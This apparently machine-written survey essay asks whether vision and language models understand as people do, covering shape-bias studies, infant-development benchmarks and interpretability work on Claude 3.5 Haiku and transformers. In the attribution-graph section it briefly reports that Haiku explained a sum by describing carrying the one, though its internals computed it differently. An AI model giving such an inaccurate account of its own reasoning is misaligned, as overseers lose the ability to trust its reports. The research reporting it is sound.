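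The test has serious faults. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that many of its "textures" contain shapes. The texture for bottles was a picture of many bottles. Style transfer also spread the texture over the background, so it covered more of the image than the object did. The icons that people clicked on were outlines, which may have biased them towards shape.

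In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also object to the formula. The shape bias leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that names them in 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose among all of ImageNet's labels, they named the shape in only 4% of the cue-conflict images on average and the texture in 21%, so the shape bias left out most of their answers.

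### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of setting shape against texture. They used 50 photographs in each of 16 categories. The 20 participants saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of words. Cutting the photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces disturbed large-scale shape, and a 6×6 grid disturbed local shape as well. A smoothing filter weakened texture while keeping the main edges, and conversion to grey removed colour. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

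| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The 28% is the most informative result because shuffling small pieces leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that relied on texture alone should have done almost as well as before. Burgert and colleagues infer that the older networks relied mainly on local shape, such as short stretches of outline. Networks with better training did much better, and CLIP, which learnt from captions, did almost as well as people.

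The 80% for smoothed texture is weaker evidence. Burgert and colleagues measured that smoothing left about half of the fine surface variation in place, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. Because the shuffle was more severe, comparing 80% with 28% cannot show which cue matters more to the network. They also acknowledge that shuffling creates false edges where the pieces meet.

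People still scored 97% after the 3×3 shuffle destroyed the arrangement of the object's larger parts, which fits poorly with premise 1. A single piece, such as one showing a dog's face, was probably enough for them to pick the right answer from 16. People evidently take shortcuts too when they can identify the object from one part.

### Fragments and whole shapes

Because telltale parts survive shuffling, the experiment doesn't show whether a network also uses the whole. Silhouettes come closer to testing this. In 2018 Nicholas Baker and colleagues concluded from scrambled silhouettes that networks do not classify objects by their global shape. In 2022 Baker and James Elder cut silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half and joined the halves again. This keeps most of the local curves but breaks up the animal's overall shape. They concluded that networks fail to capture people's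 sensitivity to the overall configuration. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) notes two limits of the method. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and a black silhouette can hide subtle differences.

In a 2016 study that Funke and colleagues describe, Shimon Ullman's group looked for the smallest fragments of a photograph that people can recognise. The group cropped or blurred the photograph step by step until more than half of the participants could no longer name the object. Between the last recognisable fragment and the next smaller one, the share of people who named the object correctly fell abruptly, by 71 percentage points on average. The drop was only 14 points for computer vision programs shown the same fragments. Ullman's group concluded that human vision uses features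 and processes that the programs of the time lacked.

But the group had chosen those fragments by testing people. When Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a BagNet instead of people, its confidence in the right answer fell by 0.99 from one fragment to the next. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.71, since it measures one network's confidence and not a share of participants. Still, people and networks can both recognise small fragments, though not the same ones, and the result removes the evidence that only people are sensitive to small losses of detail.

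A more direct test of whole-shape recognition arranges the same pieces in two ways. Doshi and colleagues used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one object, such as a wolf, in one order and another, such as an elephant, in a different order. A model gets a point only if it names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed once in 81 attempts. BagNets scored between 1% and 6%, so the joins between tiles were not enough to identify the objects.

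The best of 86 models scored nearly as well as people, while ResNet-50 scored 17%. Two vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and exchange information among them, had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76% and 75%. But the one trained on labels scored 24% on the tiles, and the other, SigLIP, which learnt from images paired with text, scored 78%. All these scores are multiples of 1/72, so the test apparently has only 72 pairs, but a gap of 54 points is still far too large to be due to chance.

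Shape bias, the older measure, can rise because a network uses texture less, even if the network gets no better at perceiving the whole. Training on repainted photographs raised shape bias a great deal but had little or no effect on the tile score.

### What happens between the layers

Doshi and colleagues compared how similarly each layer represented pairs of pictures, to locate the change from tiles to objects. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another high scorer trained with text, a wolf and an elephant made from the same tiles were more alike than two wolves made from different tiles. The two wolves started growing more alike just past the midpoint. By the end, they were more alike than the wolf and the elephant, and sharing tiles made no difference. ResNet-50 never made this change from tiles to objects.

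The team also interfered with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. The tile score collapsed when they stopped patches in the middle layers from exchanging information with distant patches, but changed little when they cut off nearby patches instead. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of scores because it shows that the network's answers depend on a middle stage that combines distant parts of the image.

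Even networks trained only on labels develop some sensitivity to shape. Kubilius and colleagues tested three of them on drawings of everyday objects, counting only each network's top guess. The networks named 80% to 90% of the colour drawings correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15% for grey versions and by a further 30% for silhouettes, where the networks did worse than people but far better than chance. A second experiment used nine invented shapes that differed both in proportions (tall, square or wide) and in character (spiky, smooth or blocky). People judged similarity by character. Similarity in the networks gradually came closer to people's judgements through the layers, while its match to raw pixel similarity dropped sharply near the top. The networks were also sensitive to the properties on which Biederman based his geons, which stay the same across viewpoints.

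These results contradict a strong version of premise 3. They don't show that the networks represent parts as parts, since a network can be sensitive to a curved axis without describing the object as a curved cylinder standing on a wedge. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* reports that convolutional networks can learn spatial relations between features when the pictures have little texture, but that the features they need still span at most 4% to 5% of the image.

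It is also unclear which human stage the layers should match. Eberhardt, Cader and Serre (2016) had people decide very quickly whether a photograph contained an animal, and compared their choices with predictions from successive layers of three networks. The later layers were more accurate, but people's choices agreed best with the middle ones. A hurried person may answer from features of intermediate complexity, before forming a complete 3-D model.

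Higher accuracy does not always make a network a better model of the brain. In the early 2010s, researchers found that the better a network recognised objects, the better its units predicted the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that monkeys and people use for recognising objects. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, show that the trend has reversed. The match improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when they explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and then declined. In a second set of recordings, EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

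Networks have also diverged from people in which regions of a photograph matter to them. In an online game, people highlighted the informative parts of ImageNet photographs, but the most accurate networks relied more on backgrounds and even watermarks. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to use the regions that people had highlighted, the networks matched the monkey neurons better.

However, a poor match with neurons doesn't mean a stage is missing. EVA-CLIP, which is in the same family as EVA-02, was among the best at telling the wolf from the elephant. A network can evidently use whole shapes well while encoding them quite differently from a monkey's brain.

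### Shape in the models of 2026

Kim and colleagues replaced the cue-conflict images with 6,000 cleaner pictures in 20 categories, half of which people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and half mainly by texture, such as brain coral. They measured how high the right label came in the network's full ranking. A standard ResNet-50 was almost balanced, with a texture preference of 49%, compared with 77% on the cue-conflict images. Versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open relative of CLIP, all favoured shape. But because the new pictures show shape and texture separately, they test how well a network can use each cue by itself, not which it would follow if the two disagreed.

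Training still makes a large difference to whether networks rely on texture or shape. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), ordinary image networks trained on a small version of ImageNet mostly followed texture when it conflicted with shape. Guidance from language during training made them rely much more on shape.

Neither study included the leading commercial models. But most of the models that Athreya and Malladi tested, including commercial ones, named silhouettes more accurately than people did. Silhouettes have no texture, so the claim that networks see only texture is out of date. Surfaces and depth, the middle of Marr's scheme, have had much less attention in this debate, and Kim and colleagues say their own pictures may not fully capture three-dimensional form.

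### Whether a missing stage means less understanding

Premise 4 assumes that the stages are useful for more than naming. Biederman observes that someone who glances at an unfamiliar object can describe it, perhaps as a vertical cylinder on a tilted wedge, and can say how it differs from a similar one. The parts and the relation "on" are already explicit, so the person can use them in language and reasoning. It is much harder to see how a person could get such a description from a template or a list of features.

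Biederman thinks people recognise faces with something like a template, and people who can easily tell two similar faces apart have great difficulty saying how they differ. So even in people, a process that is good enough for recognition may provide little else.

Machines can also have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people. A person who can recognise two shapes can usually see whether they are the same, and needs only a few examples to learn a puzzle based on this. Earlier researchers had found that small networks did badly at such puzzles. Funke and colleagues got high accuracy from a ResNet-50, but used 28,000 training images. They rightly caution that people bring a lifetime of visual experience to the task, so the number of examples is not a fair measure of the difference. In early 2026, leading systems still had trouble counting. This fits premise 4, although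 nobody has shown that a missing visual stage is the cause.

The weakest part of the argument is the inference that networks understand less because they lack these stages. Someone blind from birth knows what a mug is, how to hold it and where its handle is, without having formed a visual sketch of one. Those abilities depend on some representation of the mug's shape, whether it came from sight, touch or anything else.

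Understanding an object also involves more than perceiving its shape. Warrington's patients with left-sided damage could perceive a pail's form from any angle but could not say what it was for. Those with right-sided damage knew what a pail was for once they recognised it, but could not recognise it from above. It would be arbitrary to say which group understood pails better. A network without the stages would lack one kind of knowledge, about form and space. That matters a great deal if the network has to guide a robot's hand to the pail's handle, and much less if it only has to sort photographs.

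## The order in which children and models learn

Infants react to depth, hidden objects and collisions in their first months, before they have any words. By the time a child learns the word "cup", she expects a cup to stay in the cupboard when the door closes and to fall if nothing holds it up. A model doesn't have to learn in that order, and may learn to answer engineering questions from text before it can follow a ball that rolls behind a sofa.

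According to the developmental argument, the difference in learning order suggests that models understand less than people do. People's later abilities, such as working out how a machine moves, depend on earlier ones, such as expecting hidden objects to stay where they are. If a model has the later abilities without the earlier ones, its right answers must depend on something else, most likely shortcuts. The argument requires evidence that models have this gap and a reason to think that no other foundation could support understanding.

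### Core knowledge

Infants don't search for a toy under a cloth until they are about eight months old, so the psychologist Jean Piaget thought that they slowly construct the idea of a lasting object by handling things. But searching also takes planning and control of the hands. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested five-month-olds by measuring only how long they looked. A screen swung up and over like a drawbridge, with a box behind it. The screen either stopped when it reached the box or swung all the way down, through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer when it swung all the way down, as if surprised.

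Spelke later proposed that people are born with a few systems of core knowledge, which represent objects, space, number and agents (beings that act to reach goals). The object system leads people to expect things to move as connected wholes, follow unbroken paths and push one another only on contact.

Researchers still dispute whether this knowledge is innate. Those who think it is point to how early it appears, and to newly hatched chicks, which look for a missing object behind a screen large enough to hide it. Sceptics reply that a five-month-old has been awake for more than a thousand hours and could have learnt a good deal in that time. They also question the looking times, because the full swing of the screen involves more movement and some later studies found that infants preferred it even without a box.

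Both sides agree that these abilities come early, so the developmental argument doesn't depend on which side is right. The dispute matters more for designing machines. If experience is enough for an infant, it may be enough for a network, but if infants rely on an evolved starting point, engineers may have to build one into networks too.

### Early and late abilities in vision-language models

In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) looked for the gap in 230 models released up to early 2025. They wrote 1,503 multiple-choice questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 abilities, and sorted the abilities by their stage in Piaget's theory. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and two OpenAI models on seven of the abilities.

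| Ability | Stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing where one object ends and another begins | early | 86 | 87 | 79 |
| Permanence: objects persist out of sight | early | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| Constancy: a change in appearance need not be a real change | early | 91 | 81 | 88 |
| Intuitive physics | middle | 92 | 59 | 75 |
| Seeing what others see | middle | 92 | 43 | 55 |
| Recognising what others want | late | 82 | 85 | 88 |
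| Tool use | late | 92 | 97 | 98 |

Both models did slightly better than people on the two late abilities and more than 30 points worse on permanence. GPT-4o did not fit the pattern perfectly, since it matched people at seeing the boundaries of objects, an early ability, and did worst at taking another person's view, a middle one.

As models got larger, their accuracy rose significantly less on seven of the nine early and middle abilities than on the late ones, and it fell on perspective-taking. Training models to reason before answering made no significant difference to ten of the twelve abilities.

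Scores on permanence, space and continuity also correlated only weakly with scores on most later abilities. This supports the argument more directly, because it suggests that the late abilities in these models do not depend on the early ones. But Li and colleagues found that most of their 12 abilities predicted how well a model did on public benchmarks. Neither result establishes which abilities depend on others, since a model with better training may be better at many unrelated things.

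In the published table, seven of the 30 models show almost the reverse profile. One, InternVL3-78B, scores 74% on permanence and 35% on recognising what others want. The figures for all seven look like those of the other models with some columns swapped. A mix-up is therefore more likely than a real exception, but it leaves some doubt about which rows have the right labels.

A bigger problem is that the permanence questions may reveal little about permanence. In the paper's main example, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. A four-month-old would fail this too. A model can lose track of the right cup without expecting the ball to have vanished, so the 53% may reflect poor tracking.

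To test whether models answered correctly for the right reasons, Li and colleagues made altered versions of 45 items, keeping the question but reversing the correct answer. One item concerns a bridge that seems to narrow as it stretches into the distance. A model that has only learnt that bridges in photographs keep their width would answer this correctly, but would wrongly say the same of a bridge that really does narrow. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the original items but worse than chance on the altered ones, as would be expected if they used a shortcut of this kind. Others did the reverse. Most scored above chance on both sets, but almost none did equally well on both, whereas people did. With only 45 pairs, the result for any single model is uncertain.

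### Children's puzzles

The best-known recent test of this kind is *BabyVision* (2026), a set of 388 visual puzzles. Chen, Xie and colleagues drew on textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development, and tried to choose puzzles that need as little language as possible. The tasks include finding the odd shape out, following a tangled line, solving a maze and counting stacked blocks. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 14.2%. No model got more than 20.5% of the block-counting puzzles right, while the adults got all of them right.

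Despite its name, the benchmark tests abilities that babies don't have, such as solving mazes and reading metro maps. Its comparison with children uses only 20 of the puzzles. Twenty children in each of four age groups, from 3 to 12, attempted them in one lesson at a single school. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro was about 20 points, or four puzzles, behind the six-year-olds.

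Chen, Xie and colleagues concluded that the models lacked basic visual abilities, partly because they turned shapes and paths into words and lost detail. For example, when asked where a line led, Gemini described the line's route in sentences and switched to another line at a crossing. If putting things into words were the only obstacle, models that answer by drawing should do much better, but the best of three image generators solved 18.3% of an adapted set of puzzles, and none solved a maze. This result doesn't support the explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because image generators are different systems with their own weaknesses.

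The January scores were soon out of date. Alibaba Cloud lists its Qwen3.5 model at 52.3% in one setting and 43.3% in another. In July 2026, Kimi (2026) reported 85.7% for its K3 model, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 90.5% for Claude Fable 5. That put Fable 5 within four points of the adults, half a year after the best model had solved only half of the puzzles.

The July models could write and run Python programs while they worked, and the table has no BabyVision scores without Python. In the same table, Fable 5 scored 23% without Python and 46% with it on ZeroBench, another set of hard visual puzzles, so Python may account for a good part of the improvement on BabyVision. A model can use a program to enlarge a corner of a picture, count the pixels of one colour or search a maze systematically, which children don't do.

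A method from November 2026 shows how much of the difficulty was a matter of eyesight. *ResVision* (2026) changes how images are resized for a model and how the model inspects them. These are the averages for four models:

| Kind of puzzle | Number | Ordinary method | ResVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine differences | 163 | 42% | 78% |
| Patterns | 51 | 64% | 90% |
| Space | 91 | 40% | 68% |
| Tracking | 83 | 40% | 51% |

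Over all 388 puzzles, accuracy rises from 44% to about 72%. A model that misses a small difference because it received a poor image does not lack the concept of "different", any more than a short-sighted child does. This removes much of the support for the conclusion drawn in January. Tracking is the exception, since it improved least, and following one line through a tangle is also the task most like keeping track of an object's identity. The July totals don't show that tracking is solved. If all of Fable 5's mistakes had been on tracking puzzles, it would have solved only 56% of them and still scored 90.5% overall.

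### Impossible videos

Researchers can test video models in much the same way as Baillargeon tested infants. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains the method. The model watches two videos, one possible and one impossible, and the researchers calculate a surprise score for each frame. For a model that predicts what comes next, a simple version of the average over T frames is

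surprise = (1/T) × Σₜ ‖predictionₜ − what happenedₜ‖

The model passes if the impossible video gets the higher surprise score, so a model that guesses will pass about half the time. This measure has the same weakness as infants' looking times, because a video can be surprising for reasons unrelated to physics. Designers reduce the problem by making the two videos as similar as possible.

*IntPhys 2* (2025) tests four principles close to Spelke's: permanence, immutability (an object does not change into something else), continuity (it does not jump from place to place) and solidity (it does not pass through other objects). Its scenes are computer-generated, with moving shadows, natural obstructions and sometimes a moving camera. People performed almost perfectly, while most of the models performed at chance as of August 2025.

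Models had done far better on the simpler scenes of the first IntPhys test. Earlier in 2025, a team at Meta reported that V-JEPA, a network trained to fill in missing parts of ordinary videos, was right on 98% of that test's pairs. Versions trained on only a week's worth of video scored above chance. Nobody had built a concept of an object into the network, so this is some evidence that experience can produce expectations like those of core knowledge. The much lower scores on IntPhys 2 suggest that these expectations were more fragile than an infant's belief that a ball still exists, which doesn't depend on steady lighting.

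Giving models more child-like experience has not easily solved the problem. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* reports that training a V-JEPA model on footage from head-mounted cameras worn by young children did not significantly improve its performance on IntPhys 2. The footage recorded what the children saw but not their actions, and children learn about objects partly by acting on them, for example by dropping a cup.

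### Blurred pictures first

None of these tests shows that learning things in a different order causes the gaps, because that would require changing the order and measuring the effect. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment with image quality in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. Newborns see a blurred world with faint contrast and little colour. The team collected measurements of how sight matures from birth to age 25 and changed a network's training images over time to match. In one version, each pass through the photographs represented two months of life.

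Each image went through three changes. The first was a blur that faded with age. The second split the image into waves of light and dark, broad and narrow, and deleted those too weak for someone of that age to see. The third mixed a grey copy with the original:

imageₜ = (1 − Sₜ) × grey + Sₜ × colour

where Sₜ, the sensitivity to colour at age t, rises from 0 to 1. The network learnt to label objects throughout, and all the tests used sharp images.

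A ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million ordinary photographs had a shape bias of 0.34 on cue-conflict pictures, where shape and texture point to different objects, and named objects with 63.0% accuracy. The mildest version of the infant schedule raised the shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. A stronger version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The strongest version, which prioritized shape over accuracy, reached 0.90, about the level of a four-year-old.

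Shape bias is a doubtful measure by itself, but the networks also did better on a different test, in which the elements of a scene together form a hidden shape. The ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of pictures, a ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs in 14.3%, ChatGPT-4o in 15.2%, and the network with the strongest infant schedule in 36.2%. The infant schedule improved recognition of whole shapes more than repainting did, although the best network still missed nearly two thirds of them.

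The order itself had an effect. Lu and colleagues trained another network on the same degraded images in shuffled order, so that newborn and adult vision alternated at random. This network relied on shape less than the one trained in the natural order, and the difference was clearest in the middle and later parts of training.

The kind of degradation also matters a great deal. Shape bias was 0.73 when only contrast matured, 0.41 when only blur did, and 0.85 with all three changes together. Weak waves carry mostly texture and strong ones mostly outlines, so the network had little texture to learn from early in training. Part of the benefit therefore probably comes from removing a shortcut, just as a network can't rely on grass to recognize cows if no cow in its training pictures stands on grass. Many of these comparisons rest on a single trained network of each kind, so small differences between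 them mean little.

Lu and colleagues cite children born with cataracts, who can have lasting trouble recognising how the parts of an object are arranged even after surgeons remove the clouded lenses. The researchers suggest these children missed part of the slow natural progression. That explanation would fit the experiment, but the children also went without useful sight for months or years, which could do harm whatever the order.

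### Early concepts as teachers

Training a network on images that match an infant's developing eyesight doesn't give it the infant's knowledge. The network learnt the names of objects from the start of training and never had to work out that objects continue to exist. The developmental argument is about early concepts like this one, so a closer test is to give a model one of them and see what it can learn next.

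In 2012, Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman built a model that learned to recognise hands and then to tell where people were looking. They started from the fact that infants learn both skills early, although hands are small, constantly change shape and come without labels. The model had one built-in concept, a "mover", meaning something that reaches a still object and makes it move or change. In ordinary videos, the movers were mostly hands, so the model could collect examples and learn what hands look like. It then used hands to learn about gaze. People usually look at an object as they take hold of it, so each grasp gave the model an example of a face and where it was looking.

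The order matters here because the early concept selects the examples from which the model learns the next one. The team found movers a better guide than the other cues they tried. The result shows that a simple starting concept can replace a great many labels, but not that a system trained with the labels would end up with a worse idea of a hand.

### The same picture with a different history

Two systems can also produce exactly the same output but differ inside because they reached it in different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, demonstrates this with networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns the colour at that point, so drawing the values of a unit inside it as a picture shows what that unit contributes.

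One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they found interesting and a program made random changes to the networks that produced them. Over many rounds, this led to images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple that nobody had set out to make. Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks in the ordinary way to produce the same images.

The two networks produced skulls that looked the same, but they represented them differently. In the bred network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close one eye and leave the rest of the skull intact. Similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that matched no part of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits information that should be kept together, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each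 other.

Both networks would get full marks on a test that compared their drawings. The difference shows only when someone tries to change the picture, and a system faces the same difficulty when it has to adapt what it learnt to a new case. The comparison clearly shows that a perfect score on a task does not establish how a system does it, but it is weaker evidence that the order of learning matters. The bred networks went through simpler pictures first, but they also changed by random mutation, and people selected them by taste. Any of these could explain their tidy structure. The networks are also tiny, and Kumar and colleagues only hypothesize that large models have the same fault.

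### Another route to the same ability

Defenders of machine understanding can reply that children learn in the order they do because of human brains and bodies. Infants learn about hidden objects before engineering because they can see before they can read. A language model starts with text. If it later learns to follow objects as well as a person does, it seems odd to discount its understanding because of the order in which it learned, just as nobody thinks less of an adult's French because she learnt to read it before she could speak it.

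The reply is a strong objection to any claim that the human order is *necessary*. Some networks trained with text became good at recognising objects made of rearranged tiles without first seeing blurred pictures as infants do, although ChatGPT-4o, which also learnt from text, missed most of the hidden shapes in Lu and colleagues' test. On children's puzzles, the best models went from half marks to about 90% within six months, with Python to help them. This happened long after models had passed university exams, so the basic skills they added later were not necessary for all the advanced ones.

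It works less well where one ability is part of another. Predicting where a ball will come out from behind a sofa requires somehow representing that the ball is still there. That dependence comes from the task, so it applies to machines as much as to children. A model that explains how a ball rolls behind a sofa, but shows no surprise when the ball never comes out, lacks something that its explanation seemed to include, though it may have learnt the explanation well as text.

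The way a system solves a problem can also limit where its ability is useful. A model can solve a maze in a puzzle book by writing a search program. But a robot that has to catch a cup as it slides off a table has no time to write a program, and must already expect the cup to fall.

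## Intermediate steps and world models inside sequence predictors

A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the text before it. The loss depends only on that prediction, so training doesn't directly require the model to keep track of things like falling cups. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", most people would think of Texas first and then of its capital. A model could follow the same two steps, or it could have learnt that "Austin" often appears in sentences like this one. Either method gives the same word, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out which one the model used.

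### Attribution graphs

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it at each layer. Attention moves information between tokens, and groups of artificial neurons then process each token's list separately. Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret one by one.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, got around this problem by building a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of Haiku's neurons using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each tends to respond to inputs that have something in common, such as mentions of Texas. For a given prompt, they can calculate how much each active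 feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They draw the result as an attribution graph, in which points are features and arrows are contributions. The complete graph is too large to read, so they delete the weak arrows and group similar features by hand.

The graph describes the substitute, which matches Haiku only roughly and copies its attention patterns without explaining them. The team therefore treats each graph as a hypothesis and tests it on Haiku itself by suppressing one group of features, or switching on another, and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. Pfungst used the same logic when he put blinders on Clever Hans.

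Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. These cases show that Haiku can work in certain ways, but not how often it does.

### A diagnosis, a capital and a sum

One prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The question was which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Haiku's most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned.

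In the graph, the features for pregnancy and blood pressure activated features for preeclampsia, which in turn activated features for its other symptoms. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the team suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's first suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders. This is good evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate diagnosis. Damaging an arbitrary part of the network might also have changed the answer, but probably not to one that fits the rival diagnosis.

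Other medical prompts gave less clear results. For a man with tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Haiku proposed asking about chest pain, an excellent question for distinguishing heart failure from a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. But the listed symptoms contributed only weakly to the features for the second condition, and the team could not tell whether Haiku had compared the two conditions.

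Haiku did use Texas as an intermediate step in completing the sentence about Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones, left the capital-naming ones largely unaffected, and made Haiku name other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". But the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The swap shows that the two-step route can control the answer, but not how much each route normally contributes, because the team often had to push features well beyond their usual range.

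For 36 + 59, Haiku used a method that schools don't teach. One group of features handled rough sizes, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another group used only the last digits, and a 6 and a 9 give a number that ends in 5. Together they give 95. The estimate is off by 3, but this does no harm. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the nearest one is correct as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. (Asked how it got the answer, Haiku described carrying the one, which isn't what the graph shows.)

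The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active outside arithmetic exercises, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, the year before it was founded, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998. Haiku had therefore learnt something more general than the answers to particular sums.

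A model that produces one token at a time can also prepare for a word well before producing it. Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one ending in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. The team then switched on features for a chosen word at that point in 25 other poems, and the next line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the substitute network missed them.

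### Sound and crude methods side by side

The Dallas graph contains both a chain of reasoning and a path that bypasses it, and the model computed the sum by combining two methods that would each be useless alone. Queloz and Beckmann think such combinations are typical. They call language models "polyphonic", meaning that many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer, and they collect evidence from several other teams.

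Some research shows that different mechanisms in a network can do the same job. To complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the early language model GPT-2 uses attention heads that copy the name "Mary". If researchers switch off one of these heads, heads in later layers compensate. Another team searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could perform a task without the rest of the network. They repeated the search twenty times, penalising the reuse of connections, and found several sets with little overlap.

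Queloz and Beckmann conclude that one good performance is weaker evidence of a wider ability in a language model than in a person. In one study, GPT-2 learnt to reliably sort film reviews into positive and negative, but it partly used actors' names to do so. Replacing an actor's name with one that had appeared mostly in the opposite kind of review often reversed the classification.

A single failure does not prove that a model lacks an ability, either. Language models sometimes fail to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweigh reliable ones. When researchers strengthened the reliable ones, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%, so the models already had the ability.

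Findings about a model's internals can mislead in similar ways. If a sound procedure is inactive in some cases, the model may still understand those cases, because it may be using a different sound procedure. A crude rule doesn't show that the model lacks understanding either. In the sum, for example, the model combines the crude result "near 92" with the last digit to get the exact answer. For this reason, Queloz and Beckmann object to Freeborn's word "fractured", which suggests that a mixture of methods must be a defect.

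These points are correct, but they make claims of understanding harder to refute. A defender can respond to almost any failure by supposing that a good mechanism was present but overridden. This reply deserves weight only when someone identifies the mechanism, as the researchers did with the parentheses. Queloz and Beckmann partly guard against such replies by requiring the sound mechanism to control the output. That control is also what matters to a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis.

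A single attribution graph is a reason to trust a model only in cases much like the one the graph describes. A procedure that the model uses for many tasks is better evidence. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with openly available weights, uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for ordinary addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To work out which month is eight months after June, it converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and in later layers converts 14 to February. If it also uses those neurons for sums it hasn't seen before, it will probably get them right.

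### Reaching the result without the steps

Some tasks seem to demand one step after another. To know whether a light is on after a hundred inputs, each of which either presses the switch or leaves it alone, a person would normally keep track after every input. The switch is a simple automaton, a device with a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here qₜ is the state after the t-th input, σₜ, and δ is the rule. Applying δ one input at a time takes as many steps as there are inputs, but a transformer usually has far fewer layers than its text has tokens.

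Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer doesn't need a layer for every step. For any automaton with finitely many states, some transformer gives exactly the right state after each of T inputs, with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of T. The proof works because a network can combine inputs without knowing the state between them. For example, if a button switches a light on and off, two presses leave the light as it was, whichever state it started in. The first round combines neighbouring inputs, the next combines the resulting pairs, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for a hundred inputs, since 2⁷ = 128.

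The switch needs only one layer, which can count all the presses and check whether the total is odd. For a large class of automata, a fixed number of layers is enough however long the sequence gets. For the rest, the smallest of which has 60 states, no fixed number is enough unless two standard classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are equal in power.

The theorem proves only that such networks exist, so Liu and colleagues also tested whether training produces them. They trained transformers with up to 16 layers on sequences of 100 inputs for 19 automata. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy. Memorisation can't explain this, because the networks were trained on at most a million sequences, and even with only two possible inputs there are about 10³⁰ sequences of that length.

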